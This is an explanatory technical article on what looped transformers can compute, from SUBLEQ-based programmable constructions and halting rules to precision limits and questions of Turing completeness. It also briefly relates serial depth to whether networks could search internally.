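# What looped transformers can compute, and what this says about search inside neural networks

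## What is a looped transformer, and what does a result about its power claim?

A looped transformer is a neural network that passes its data through the same block of layers several times before giving an answer. It is a variant of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. *Universal Transformers* (2018), by Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, introduced an early version. Theorists have since proved that a looped transformer with suitable weights can run arbitrary programs, but these proofs don't establish whether any training procedure would find those weights. Experimenters have trained small looped transformers that solve longer problems than any in their training data, though good test scores alone don't reveal what computation produced the answers.

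### From a stack of layers to a loop

An ordinary transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, or single digits) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The result is a table H with one row per position in the input. Every layer revises this table in two steps. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector. It compares its query with the keys at all positions and takes a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the best matches. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d numbers per key, the formula is

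Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The *feed-forward* step then works on each position alone, through two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. After the last layer, a read-out converts the vectors into scores for possible output tokens.

In a standard transformer, designers choose the number of layers before training, and each layer has its own weights. A 24-layer model therefore does 24 rounds of attention and feed-forward computation in one pass, whether it is adding single-digit or thousand-digit numbers.

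A looped model reuses its layers. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, divide it into a read-in part that turns tokens into vectors, a loop body that runs repeatedly, and a read-out. For the body, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, use the update

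H(t) = f(H(t−1) + H(0)), for t = 1, 2, …, T.

Here H(0) is the embedded input, f is the shared block and T is the loop count. Using the same weights at every depth is called *weight tying*, and it lets a model get deeper without adding weights. The block in Kuo and colleagues' experiments has three layers, so 20 loops give 60 layers of computation with only three layers of weights.

The added term H(0) is called *input injection*. It gives each loop the original input again along with the latest state. With weight tying alone, H(t) = f(H(t−1)), the input enters only once, and later loops can overwrite it. The 2023 paper *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* compared the two forms on linear regression and found that, without injection, the model's error grew quickly once it ran for more loops than in training. Injection is still optional in a looped transformer.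 Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) do without it in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* because they reserve part of the input sequence for memory that the loop preserves and updates.

Because f is the same at every loop, the update doesn't indicate which loop is running. Dehghani and colleagues add this information to the state with a *step embedding*, a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that encodes the loop number. They also add a similar code for position. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses neither code, so any difference between what two loops do in its models has to come from the state itself.

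### How many loops, and who decides

The simplest choice is a constant number of loops. Ouro, ByteDance's family of looped language models, applies a shared stack of 24 or 48 layers at most four times, as Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò describe in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026). Looping a constant number of times needs fewer weights but adds no new kind of power. An untied stack of 96 layers with the same connections could do exactly the same computation as four loops of 24 layers.

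When the number of loops grows with the input length n, no single stack of fixed depth can match the model on all inputs by copying it. Fan and colleagues run n loops to find the parity of n bits and n + 1 loops to add two n-digit numbers. Theorists often study slower growth. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, for example, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) consider loop counts that grow like a power of log n. A formula outside the network still sets the number of loops for each input in advance.

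The remaining option is a *halting rule* that reads the current state. In the universal transformer every position has its own. When a position halts, the model copies its vector forward unchanged until all positions have halted or the loop reaches a preset maximum. Popescu and colleagues study a version for the whole input. After loop t, a small network called a gate reads the state and gives a probability e(t) of stopping now, provided the model has not stopped already. The chance of leaving at exactly loop t is then

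q(t) = e(t) × (1 − e(1)) × … × (1 − e(t−1)),

and the model stops at the first loop where the running total of q reaches a threshold. If e(1) = 0.2 and e(2) = 0.5, then q(1) = 0.2 and q(2) = 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 ends the computation after two loops. Here too there is a maximum, which puts a constant ceiling back over the whole scheme.

The method for setting the loop count may also differ between training and testing. Fan and colleagues gave their models the correct loop count for every training example. At test time, they either supplied it again or tried many counts and kept the one at which the model was most confident. "Adaptive depth" in such a paper can therefore depend on information that the network did not compute itself.

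### The other loop, through written text

Language models already loop in another way. The network produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Tokens that are intermediate steps towards an answer form a *chain of thought*, which gives an ordinary transformer more serial steps without changing its layers. Each pass of this outer loop adds one readable token from a finite vocabulary, while a loop in depth passes on the entire table of vectors and writes nothing. A looped language model has both, with several loops in depth for each token it writes.

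A theorem about one loop does not automatically hold for the other, and the difference can be large. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, a 2026 paper, derives error bounds for an ordinary transformer that learns parity. The bound grows exponentially with input length if the model must answer in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the running result. These are upper bounds, so the exponential one does not prove that a single pass must fail.

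The number of serial steps also bears on the AI safety question of whether a network could search within its own activations by generating candidate plans, scoring them and picking one. Researchers use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that runs such a search towards an objective of its own. Search is partly serial because a planner must work out a move before assessing its consequences. A stack of 48 layers allows at most 48 dependent layer steps in one forward pass, however hard the problem, and a longer chain has to go through written tokens. Looping removes this limit if the number of loops can grow with the problem. Ouro's larger model has 48 layers and four loops, which limits it to 192 steps.

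### Turing completeness, precision and padding

The strongest claims about looped transformers compare them with a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell and, following its rules, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and changes its internal state. For any program that runs on an ordinary computer, some Turing machine does the same job. A type of model is *Turing complete* if it can simulate every Turing machine on every input, with no fixed limit on time or memory. The definition does not require the simulation to be fast or to be learned through training.

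A looped transformer's running time is the number of loops it performs. If a formula in n sets that number, the model cannot be fully Turing complete, because some machines run longer than the formula allows and some never stop. Its memory is the state that one loop passes to the next, and the size of that state depends on *precision*, the number of bits that hold each number. With n positions, D numbers per position and b bits per number, the state has n × D × b bits, so it can take at most 2^(nDb) different values. A model with no step embedding that has not halted after 2^(nDb) loops must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same states forever. A looped transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of positions therefore cannot simulate a machine that needs more than nDb bits of memory.

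Proofs get around this in different ways. Giannou and colleagues observe that earlier proofs of Turing completeness typically needed very high or infinite precision. A number with unlimited digits can store a whole tape, but hardware that works with 16 or 32 bits per number can't do this. A milder assumption lets precision grow with log n. Giving each of n positions a distinct label takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million positions, and Svete and colleagues treat that amount per position as the minimum for their main results. They also use *padding*, blank positions appended to the input, which the model can use as working memory and for parallel computation. With n² blanks, an input of 100 tokens has 10,000 extra positions.

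Theorems also differ in whether they provide one set of weights for inputs of all lengths or a separate model for each length. Without restrictions, a family of separate models can solve problems that no program can, as an example from Svete and colleagues shows. If all Turing machines are numbered, no program can take a string of N ones and decide, for every N, whether machine number N ever halts. A family with a separate model for each N can do it by storing one bit per model, the right answer, even though nobody could build the family. Svete and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a simple algorithm can construct every member.

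### Three questions, with parity as the example

Parity is whether a string of n bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Fan and colleagues' program computes it one bit at a time. Each loop shifts the input one place to the right and combines the bit that arrives with a running answer by XOR. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For the input 1011, the bits arrive in the order 1, 1, 0, 1. The running answer starts at 0 and becomes 1, 0, 0 and finally 1, which correctly indicates an odd number of ones.

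Expressivity is about whether some choice of weights can compute a function. A looped transformer can compute parity, because a transformer block of fixed size can perform the shift and the XOR. But parity does not need a loop. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs an ordinary four-layer transformer that computes it at every length with standard softmax attention. Two layers are enough under less realistic assumptions. One layer is too few, which the paper proves using average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. Parity's average sensitivity is n, while a single layer's grows hardly faster than √n.

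Learnability concerns whether training finds those weights, and here the ordinary transformer does badly. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives an exact solution for parity, but reports that transformers trained with the same position codes and the same number of layers and heads did not learn the task. Around the right value of one key weight, the error oscillates so fast that gradient descent, which follows the local slope, has little chance of settling there. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) traced the difficulty to the shape of the loss for functions that react to every bit. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for long enough inputs, the weight settings that compute parity have zero volume, so a random starting point almost surely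 misses them. This result concerns where training starts, and Kövér and colleagues call it a first step towards explaining which weights training can reach.

By contrast, the looped models that Fan and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 bits had near-perfect accuracy beyond 40 bits. The training data included only questions, final answers and the number of loops to run, though the loop count is a substantial hint because it ties one loop to one bit. Success can also vary from run to run. In Kuo and colleagues' experiments on binary addition, some looped models stayed correct on longer inputs, while others with similar accuracy at the training lengths failed almost as soon as inputs exceeded those lengths.

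High accuracy does not show whether a trained model uses the one-bit-per-loop method. Kaissis and colleagues trained a loop that was right on every 40-bit test string, and on the alternating input 0101… its state at the answer position cycled through four clusters. That fits the method well, because the running parity of alternating bits repeats the cycle 0, 1, 1, 0. The models of Popescu and colleagues must work differently, because they reached 99.6% accuracy on strings of 1 to 40 bits with about 1.3 loops on average and never more than six. They were trained on those same lengths, so their shortcut may not extend to longer strings.

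Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained three parity models on strings of up to 20 bits, then tested them on strings of 101 to 500 bits, reading out the answer after n loops. Accuracy was 35%, 44% and 45%, all below chance. Timing seems to be part of the problem. The loop at which correct answers appeared drifted away from loop n by 0.6 to 1.3 loops for every 100 additional bits. This drift is too small to notice over 20 bits, so a model can pass every test at that length without having learned the exact program.

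## How can one fixed block of layers run any program?

The parity program in the previous section has one task built into its weights. Giannou and colleagues made a single block of layers run any program by putting the program in the input, next to the data. The weights act as a computer's processor, which runs any software by repeatedly fetching an instruction, carrying it out, and moving to the next. Each loop of the transformer performs one such cycle. A longer program takes up more of the input and usually needs more loops, but the block keeps the same number of layers.

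### A computer with one instruction

The processor has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". SUBLEQ(a, b, c) means:

mem[b] := mem[b] − mem[a]; if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next instruction.

Here mem[a] is the number in the memory cell with address a. Programmers can build the usual operations from this one. Subtracting a cell that holds −1 adds one. Subtracting a cell from itself sets it to zero, and the program then always jumps because zero passes the test. To add x to y, a program sets a spare cell to zero, subtracts x from it, and then subtracts the spare cell from y.

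Giannou and colleagues prove that SUBLEQ is Turing complete by translating programs for a *Minsky machine* into it. A Minsky machine is an idealized computer that is Turing complete with only two commands. The first adds 1 to a register, and the second jumps if a register is zero and otherwise subtracts 1 from it. The first becomes one SUBLEQ instruction and the second becomes five. Turing completeness requires unlimited memory, which a transformer with a fixed number of positions doesn't have.

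The input table has one column per position and three regions: a scratchpad that serves as a small workspace, a memory that holds one integer per column, and a region for the commands. Each command consists of three addresses, a, b and c. The scratchpad also contains a *program counter*, the address of the command to run next. Every column has its own address and a marker bit that distinguishes scratchpad columns from the rest. All entries are −1, 0 or 1, and each integer takes N entries, one per binary digit.

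### Attention as a pointer

A processor must be able to find the contents of an address, and here attention does this. With n columns, each address consists of the log₂ n binary digits of the column's number, with −1 in place of 0. Among 16 columns, column 6 (0110 in binary) has the address (−1, +1, +1, −1). The inner product of this address with itself is 4. With the address of column 7 (0111) it is 2, and with the address of column 9 (1001), which differs in every digit, it is −4. An address always has a higher inner product with itself than with any other address.

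To look up column 6, the scratchpad uses a copy of that address as its query, and each column uses its own address as its key. Giannou and colleagues multiply the inner products of the query and keys by a number λ, and softmax turns the results into weights. When λ is large, almost all the weight falls on the matching column, and attention copies its contents. (The paper calls λ the temperature, although a higher temperature usually means a flatter softmax.)

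The scratchpad column holds a copy of the address, so it matches the query as closely as the target column does. Each gets half the weight, so attention returns the average of their contents. To recover the target's contents, the feed-forward step doubles the average and subtracts the scratchpad's old contents. If the scratchpad holds 4 and the target holds 10, the average is 7, and 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. To write to memory, the feed-forward step instead subtracts the target's old contents from the doubled average. The target column also receives the average 7, so its new value is 2 × 7 − 10 = 4, which is the scratchpad's value. The marker bit determines which of the two columns changes.

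Softmax never gives a mismatched column a weight of exactly zero, so a little of every other column leaks into the copy. In their error analysis, Giannou and colleagues use the fact that a wrong address scores at least 1 below the right one. Each wrong column then gets at most e^(−λ) times the weight of the match. The weight on the match is therefore at least

1 / (1 + n e^(−λ)) > 1 − n e^(−λ),

and the leakage is less than n e^(−λ). For 1,024 positions and λ = 10, this bound is 1,024 × 0.000045, or about 4.6%. At λ = 20 it falls to about two parts in a million. (These figures leave out the scratchpad's match with itself, which only splits the weight between two columns.)

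The true leakage is far smaller, because changing one digit lowers the inner product by 2 rather than 1, and most addresses differ from the target in several digits. Grouping the 1,024 addresses by how many digits differ from the target gives an exact weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−2λ))¹⁰ on the match. At λ = 10 the leakage is about 20 billionths, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the weight to 1.

### One cycle with numbers

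Suppose a table has 16 columns and uses four-bit integers. Columns 0 to 3 are the scratchpad. Columns 4 to 7 are memory cells holding 0, −1, 3 and 5. Columns 8, 9 and 10 all contain the command SUBLEQ(6, 7, 15), which subtracts the 3 in cell 6 from cell 7 and jumps to column 15 if the result is zero or less. Column 15 contains the command that ends the program. The program counter starts at 8, and the first loop goes as follows.

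1. Fetch: one attention head looks up column 8 and copies the addresses 6, 7 and 15 into the scratchpad. This takes one layer.
2. Read: two heads work side by side, one looking up cell 6 and the other cell 7, and they bring back 3 and 5. This also takes one layer.
3. Subtract: the feed-forward steps compute 5 − 3 with the method that ordinary processors use. They flip the digits of 3 (0011 becomes 1100), add one (1101), and add the result to 5 (0101). Dropping the overflow leaves 0010, which is 2. The three operations take a layer each, with attention switched off.
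4. Write: attention copies the 2 into cell 7, again in one layer.
5. Update the program counter: a feed-forward step sets a flag f to 1 if the result is negative or zero. Here f = 0, so the counter moves on to 9. This stage takes three layers.
6. Round: a last layer restores every entry to exactly −1, 0 or 1.

The construction computes all digits of a sum at once, whereas carrying from right to left, as on paper, would seem to need one layer per digit. This works because digit i of the sum, counting from the right, depends only on s, the sum of the two numbers formed by the inputs' lowest i digits. In binary, for example, the second digit is 1 when s is 2, 3 or 6 and 0 when s is 0, 1, 4 or 5. Six ReLU units can test for those ranges, where ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) is the non-linear function in the feed-forward step.

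The choice between jumping and moving on also needs no special machinery. If p₊ is the address of the next command and p_c is the jump address, the new counter is

2 ReLU(p₊ − f) + 2 ReLU(p_c − (1 − f)) − 1,

applied to each entry. With f = 0 the second term vanishes and the formula returns p₊. With f = 1 the first term vanishes and it returns p_c.

In the second loop the same weights subtract 3 from 2. The result is −1, so the flag is 1 and the counter jumps to 15, skipping the third copy of the command.

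| Loop | Command at column | Subtraction | Result ≤ 0? | Next column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 | no | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 − 3 = −1 | yes | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | −1 − 0 = −1 | yes | 15 |

The command in column 15 is SUBLEQ(4, 5, 15). It subtracts 0 from a cell that always holds −1, so memory doesn't change, and then jumps to itself. Every further loop does the same, so the answer in cell 7 is the same after 3 loops or 3,000.

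Giannou and colleagues prove that T loops execute T instructions, but their construction has no halting rule, so whoever runs the model has to choose T. If T is too small, the program won't finish, while extra loops only waste computation. An outside observer could add a halting rule by checking whether the program counter has reached the end command.

### Why errors don't build up

Each lookup adds a small error, and a program may run for millions of loops. The rounding step keeps these errors from accumulating. For a chosen tolerance ε below 0.5, it replaces each entry b with

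[ReLU(b + 1 − ε) − ReLU(b + ε) + ReLU(b − ε) − ReLU(b − 1 + ε)] / (1 − 2ε) − 1.

The graph of this function is a staircase with flat steps at −1, 0 and 1 and ramps between them. With ε = 0.1, an entry of 0.93 becomes exactly 1 and an entry of −0.04 becomes exactly 0. An entry of 0.8 is outside the tolerance, so it falls on a ramp and becomes 0.875. As long as the errors within one loop stay within the tolerance, the next loop starts from a table with no errors, so one value of λ is enough for runs of any length.

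The required λ depends on the amount of memory. Giannou and colleagues show that if a table has d rows and n columns, and no entry is larger than G, a copy has total error below ε when λ exceeds ln(G d n³ / ε). For N-bit integers, the table has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 rows, so doubling the number of columns adds eight rows. With eight-bit integers and an error of 0.01, a table with 1,024 columns needs 105 rows and a λ of about 30. With roughly a million columns, it needs 185 rows and a λ of about 51.

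This growth is slow, but longer addresses still need a wider block with more weights. The construction is therefore a family of models, one for each address length, and a simple procedure produces all of them.

The SUBLEQ lemma in the 2023 preprint gives nine layers and two heads. The stages listed above add up to ten layers, but the preprint saves one by merging part of the subtraction into an earlier layer. The version that Giannou and colleagues published at the ICML conference the same year gives ten. That version also gives the width as growing with log N instead of N, which doesn't fit its own layout, where each of an integer's N digits has a separate row.

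### From subtraction to matrix algebra

Writing useful software with subtraction alone would be slow, so Giannou and colleagues generalize SUBLEQ to an instruction called FLEQ:

mem[c] := f_m(mem[a], mem[b]); if mem[flag] ≤ 0, go to instruction p.

The number m specifies which of M built-in functions to run, such as multiplication or square root, and the operands can be whole vectors or matrices. Each function is a small transformer that works in its own strip of rows in the scratchpad. In every loop, the feed-forward steps move the operands into the strip for function m and later copy the result back. The functions run in parallel, so adding more makes the block wider, while its depth depends only on the deepest function. In the general theorem, the block has nine layers plus those of the deepest function. Transposing a matrix takes four, which gives the 13 layers that the paper reports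 for its main applications.

One of these is matrix inversion by Newton's method, which improves a guess X for the inverse of A with the rule X := X(2I − AX), where I is the identity matrix. For the single number 4 and a first guess of 0.1, the rule gives 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching 0.25. In the FLEQ program, each improvement takes six commands, so it needs six loops through the 13 layers. The second application, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most.

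The third is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The looped transformer trains a linear model or a two-layer network whose weights are stored as numbers in its memory region, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. For the linear model, the program has 16 commands and an end command, and it moves through the training examples by rewriting the addresses inside its own commands. An optimization process can thus run entirely within a transformer's activations, though here a person wrote both the procedure and its objective.

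The paper lists one head for each of these three applications. That seems too low, because the paper's general theorem adds up the heads of all the built-in functions, and the inversion program uses three functions with one head each.

Rounding also can't correct errors in these programs, because the entries of a matrix can be any real numbers. Giannou and colleagues instead make each loop more accurate. To keep the total error below ε after T loops, each loop may add at most ε/T. This requires λ to grow with ln T, so the weights now depend on the length of the run. The calculation also assumes that no step magnifies earlier errors. If each step can multiply them by some factor r above 1, the error allowed per loop shrinks by a factor of r^T, and λ has to grow in proportion to T.

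Multiplication also requires precise arithmetic. To get a product x out of softmax, the construction uses the approximation e^(cx) ≈ 1 + cx, which holds when cx is small. It computes e^(cx), subtracts 1 and divides by c. With c = 0.01 and x = 2 the answer is 2.02, and a smaller c gives a better approximation. But in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so with c = 0.001, rounding would give the same answer for the products 2 and 2.4. Achieving the theorem's arbitrarily small error therefore requires numbers with more digits as well as a sharper softmax.

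### Programs without attention

A looped network can run programs without attention, though attention makes the lookup more elegant. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (Liang, Sha and colleagues, 2024) proves that a looped network of 23 plain feed-forward layers can execute SUBLEQ. A single vector with n entries holds the registers, program counter, commands and data. With n = 1,024 and a program of 20 commands, the paper's formula leaves room for 382 one-bit memory cells.

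The plain network's drawback is the number of weights it needs. A transformer applies the same weights to every column, so its width can grow with the logarithm of memory. In the plain network, every memory cell is a separate input with its own weights, and each layer has an n × n matrix. For n = 1,024, that is about a million entries per layer and 24 million in total, and doubling n quadruples the number. Most of these entries have a simple structure, which Liang and colleagues use to reduce one pass to about n log n operations.

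They compare this with n² operations for a looped transformer and conclude that the plain network is more efficient. The comparison assumes that every column attends to every other, but Giannou and colleagues had already pointed out that only the scratchpad columns need to attend to the whole table. With that restriction, the number of operations per layer is proportional to n times the number of rows, which for integers of fixed size is again about n log n, so the plain network's speed advantage mostly disappears. Its construction still shows that the ability to run arbitrary programs isn't unique to transformers. A network needs a memory that survives from one loop to the next, a way to address it and a conditional jump.

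### One set of weights for graphs of any size

The SUBLEQ transformer gets wider as its memory grows. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) removes this dependence for algorithms on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, so its models have the same number of weights for a graph with ten nodes as for one with a thousand. They use 17 layers to find shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, 17 to visit all nodes breadth-first, 15 to visit them depth-first, and 22 to find strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another).

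Two changes make this possible. The first keeps the graph out of the table that the loop updates. A separate matrix records the edges between nodes, and special attention heads multiply their attention weights by this matrix. When a head attends to a node, the multiplication returns that node's list of edges. The second change shortens each node's address from log₂ n digits to two numbers, the sine and cosine of an angle, with the angles spaced evenly around a circle.

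Shorter addresses are harder to tell apart. If the nodes are one degree apart, an address has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0.99985 with its neighbour's. With 1,000 nodes around the circle, this gap shrinks to 0.00002. The gap is always at least 2 for addresses made of plus and minus ones. The proofs avoid the problem by replacing softmax with *hardmax*, which gives all the weight to the best match. With ordinary softmax, keeping the leakage below 1% for 1,000 nodes would require a λ of about 270,000. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis note that the sharpness would have to depend on the size of the graph, and they use softmax with added rounding layers in their tests.

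They also state the limits that finite precision sets even with hardmax. If δ is the smallest angle the machine can represent, the model can number at most 2π/δ nodes. A second limit, Ω, comes from the way the model chooses between two values c₀ and c₁ according to a condition γ that is 0 or 1. For positive values it computes

ReLU(c₀ − γΩ) + ReLU(c₁ − (1 − γ)Ω).

Subtracting Ω is meant to push the unwanted value below zero. Suppose Ω = 100, γ = 1, c₀ = 120 and c₁ = 7. The right answer is 7, but 120 − 100 leaves 20, so the formula returns 27. Numbers above Ω break the simulation. In breadth-first and depth-first search, the numbers that record the order of visits grow with the graph, so Ω also limits how many nodes the model can handle. The same weights work for every graph up to a maximum size, which depends on the number format.

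These models loop until a termination flag in the table switches on, so the number of loops depends on the graph and on the algorithm's progress. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis warn that if a graph exceeds the limits, the model may give a wrong answer or never set the flag and run forever. The SUBLEQ transformer's self-repeating end command doesn't protect against endless programs either, but a count T set outside the model always ends the run.

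### Compiled C in eight layers

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, built a working looped transformer that runs programs compiled from C. Its block has 8 layers and offers 22 instructions instead of one. It needs so few layers because all the instructions share a single subtraction layer. Before that layer, the block prepares the operands so that subtracting them gives the desired result. To add b to a, for example, it loads a and −b. A more compact arrangement of ReLU units also does the whole subtraction in one layer instead of three, and Turkcan checked it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers.

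The default model has 1,024 columns, of which 32 hold the scratchpad, 64 hold eight-bit memory cells, and 928 hold instructions. With this many columns and λ = 10, a single lookup leaks about 20 billionths by the earlier calculation, and the rounding layer tolerates errors of up to 0.1. Reading with three heads at once moves the operands further from plus or minus one, so Turkcan added a second rounding step before the subtraction. The program ends when its counter reaches column 0.

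Loom's parameter count almost doubles, from 4.7 million to 9.0 million, when its table grows from 1,024 to 2,048 columns, because Loom gives each column its own bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its results). Giannou and colleagues use the same bias terms for all columns.

The demonstrations include a playable game of Snake, which takes about 84 loops per frame by Turkcan's count, and a 9 × 9 Sudoku solver. The solver has 284 instructions and fits in a smaller model with 512 columns. An earlier version needed 1,085 instructions because, without an instruction for writing to a computed address, the compiler had to add a separate branch for each array element.

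The Sudoku program searches by backtracking. It puts a digit in an empty square, continues until it reaches a contradiction, then returns to an earlier square and tries another digit. All of this happens in the model's activations, with no written reasoning. A looped transformer with a few million parameters can therefore carry out a search if someone supplies the procedure. Here, a person wrote the procedure as a C program and placed it in the input. Nothing in the weights is specific to Sudoku or to searching, and the same method of setting them also works for Snake.

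### Weights that nobody trained

In all these constructions, the researchers worked out the weights by hand or with a formula. Giannou and colleagues speculate that large language models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines internally, but they urge caution because their way of designing weights has nothing in common with how real language models are trained. Their construction also takes finished vectors as input, with commands, addresses and a program counter already in the right rows, while a language model receives ordinary text. They list translating natural language into such commands as an open problem.

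Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give a specific reason to doubt that training would arrive at weights like these. Conditional jumps and tests of whether one number is smaller than another both switch abruptly between outcomes. A network can imitate such a switch only with a very steep function, and the steeper the function, the narrower the region of good weights around the exact solution. As with parity, gradient descent has trouble settling in that region. In their experiments, the problem got worse as they made the comparison more exact. SUBLEQ branches at every step, but they suggest that when trained networks do generalize well, the task may have an algorithm that works without conditional branching.

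## Are universal transformers with halting Turing complete?

A universal transformer is Turing complete only if its memory can grow without limit, and a halting rule does not provide that memory. Dehghani and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their model can simulate any Turing machine given sufficient memory. Later papers often shorten the claim. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) calls the universal transformer provably Turing complete "under certain conditions" but does not list them. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) states the main condition, a large enough context.

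### The argument of 2018

Dehghani and colleagues argue in one paragraph that the universal transformer is computationally universal because it can be turned into an older network, the Neural GPU, which they count as computationally universal. A Neural GPU keeps its data in a grid of cells. At every step it recomputes each cell from that cell and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere (a *convolution*), and gates control how much of the old value is kept. To turn a universal transformer into a Neural GPU, they ignore the decoder, set the attention step to return its input unchanged, and use a convolution as the feed-forward step, which their design allows. They write that the result is exactly a Neural GPU if it loops as many times as there are input symbols.

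Their appendix adds that a standard transformer with T layers must fail on some input longer than T if the task requires one step per symbol. (Four layers are enough for parity, although it looks like such a task.) According to the appendix, a universal transformer avoids this limit if its number of loops grows with the input, with or without adaptive computation time, the model's halting mechanism. This removes one obstacle to Turing completeness but doesn't prove it, and Turing completeness also requires some halting rule.

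Some solvable problems are beyond a fixed-precision universal transformer that runs n loops on an input of length n, whatever its weights. Each loop compares every position with every other, so an ordinary computer can reproduce n loops in about n × n² = n³ operations, multiplied by a constant. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result of complexity theory, shows that some solvable problems need more time than that.

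The claim that the Neural GPU is Turing complete also needs support. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) trace this claim to the model's resemblance to cellular automata. Cellular automata are Turing complete only with an unlimited number of cells, but a Neural GPU has a number of cells proportional to the size of its input. Adding blank symbols to the input is only a partial solution, they write, because nobody can decide in advance how much memory a problem will need. They then prove that a version of the Neural GPU with a constant number of parameters is Turing complete, assuming its numbers have unlimited precision.

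That theorem could repair the 2018 argument, but only if the transformer runs for more than n loops. In the proof, the network reads the input during its first n steps and holds the result of t steps of computation only at step n + t. A universal transformer that copied this network and stopped after n loops would have read the input but not started the computation. The proof also relies heavily on the gates, which the 2018 reduction doesn't specify.

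Trained models didn't show the equivalence either. Dehghani and colleagues trained universal transformers on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 400. The models got 2% of the addition problems entirely right, compared with a reported 100% for the Neural GPU, which had a special training curriculum.

### How much a fixed model can remember

A looped transformer with n positions, D numbers per position and b bits per number has a state of nDb bits, so it has M = 2^(nDb) possible states. Without step embeddings, it must halt within M loops or repeat itself forever. If it hasn't halted after M loops, it has gone through M + 1 states, including the initial one, so at least two of them must be identical, say H(i) = H(j) with i < j. The same block acts on both, so H(i+1) = H(j+1), and the run repeats with period j − i from then on. A halting rule that reads only the state didn't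 stop the run at any state in this cycle, so it never will.

Input injection doesn't affect the argument, because it adds the same H(0) at every loop. Adaptive computation time adds one more number per position, a running total of halting probability.

For 1,000 positions, a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, the state has 65,536,000 bits, or about 8.2 megabytes. The number of possible states has 19.7 million digits. At a billion loops per second, the number of loops a machine could have run since the Big Bang has only 27 digits, so the limit on running time has no practical importance. The limit on memory does matter, because an algorithm that needs 10 megabytes of working memory can't run in this model, however long it loops. Usable memory may also be far below the limit. For instance, each column of the 1,024-column SUBLEQ transformer has 105 numbers but stores only one eight-bit integer.

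Every physical computer also has finite memory, but people still call its design universal because they can add memory without changing the processor. The corresponding test for a looped transformer is what happens when it gets more positions.

If D and b stay fixed, memory grows in proportion to n, so a Turing machine can reproduce the whole run on a tape of length proportional to n. The tape holds the old table, the new table and a loop counter of nDb bits, which the machine uses to detect a run that will never halt. Some solvable problems need more memory, for example an amount proportional to n², so a universal transformer without padding can't solve them.

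The version with a convolution can reach this limit if we ignore its normalization layers. Each position holds one tape cell and, if the head is there, a mark with the machine's internal state. Suppose the head is at cell 5 in state q, reads a 1, and must write 0, move right and enter state r. In the next loop, position 5 changes to 0 and loses its mark, while position 6 gains a mark with state r because the convolution gives it access to the position on its left. All other positions stay the same. Each loop performs one step of the machine, with the same weights and the same number of bits for every n. With a halting rule and no cap on the loop count, the model can run any machine that stays within its n cells.

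Step embeddings complicate the repetition argument, because the same state can have different successors at different loops. If the loop counter has k bits and wraps around to zero, the state and counter together have 2^(nDb+k) possible values, and the argument holds with that number instead. A 32-bit counter adds 32 bits to the 65.5 million. A counter that never restarts would remove the guarantee of a repeat, but the model can't write to the counter, so its memory would still be nDb bits.

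### Where more memory can come from

Padding adds positions, but someone has to choose how many before the run begins. An outside program could restart the model with twice the padding each time the model ran out of space, but then the unlimited memory would come from that program.

Higher precision stores more in each number. Pérez and colleagues recount a method that Siegelmann and Sontag published in the 1990s. It writes a stack of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 3 for a one and the digit 1 for a zero. The stack 1, 0, 0 becomes

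3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 = 0.828125.

To read the top bit of the stack, a network computes 4x − 2, where x is the fraction that encodes the stack, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Here that gives 1. Computing 4x − 3 then removes the top bit and leaves 0.3125, which encodes 0, 0. Two stacks, one for each side of the head, make a complete tape. However, a 16-bit number can hold at most eight symbols this way. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that proofs of this type need precision that grows in proportion to the tape's length.

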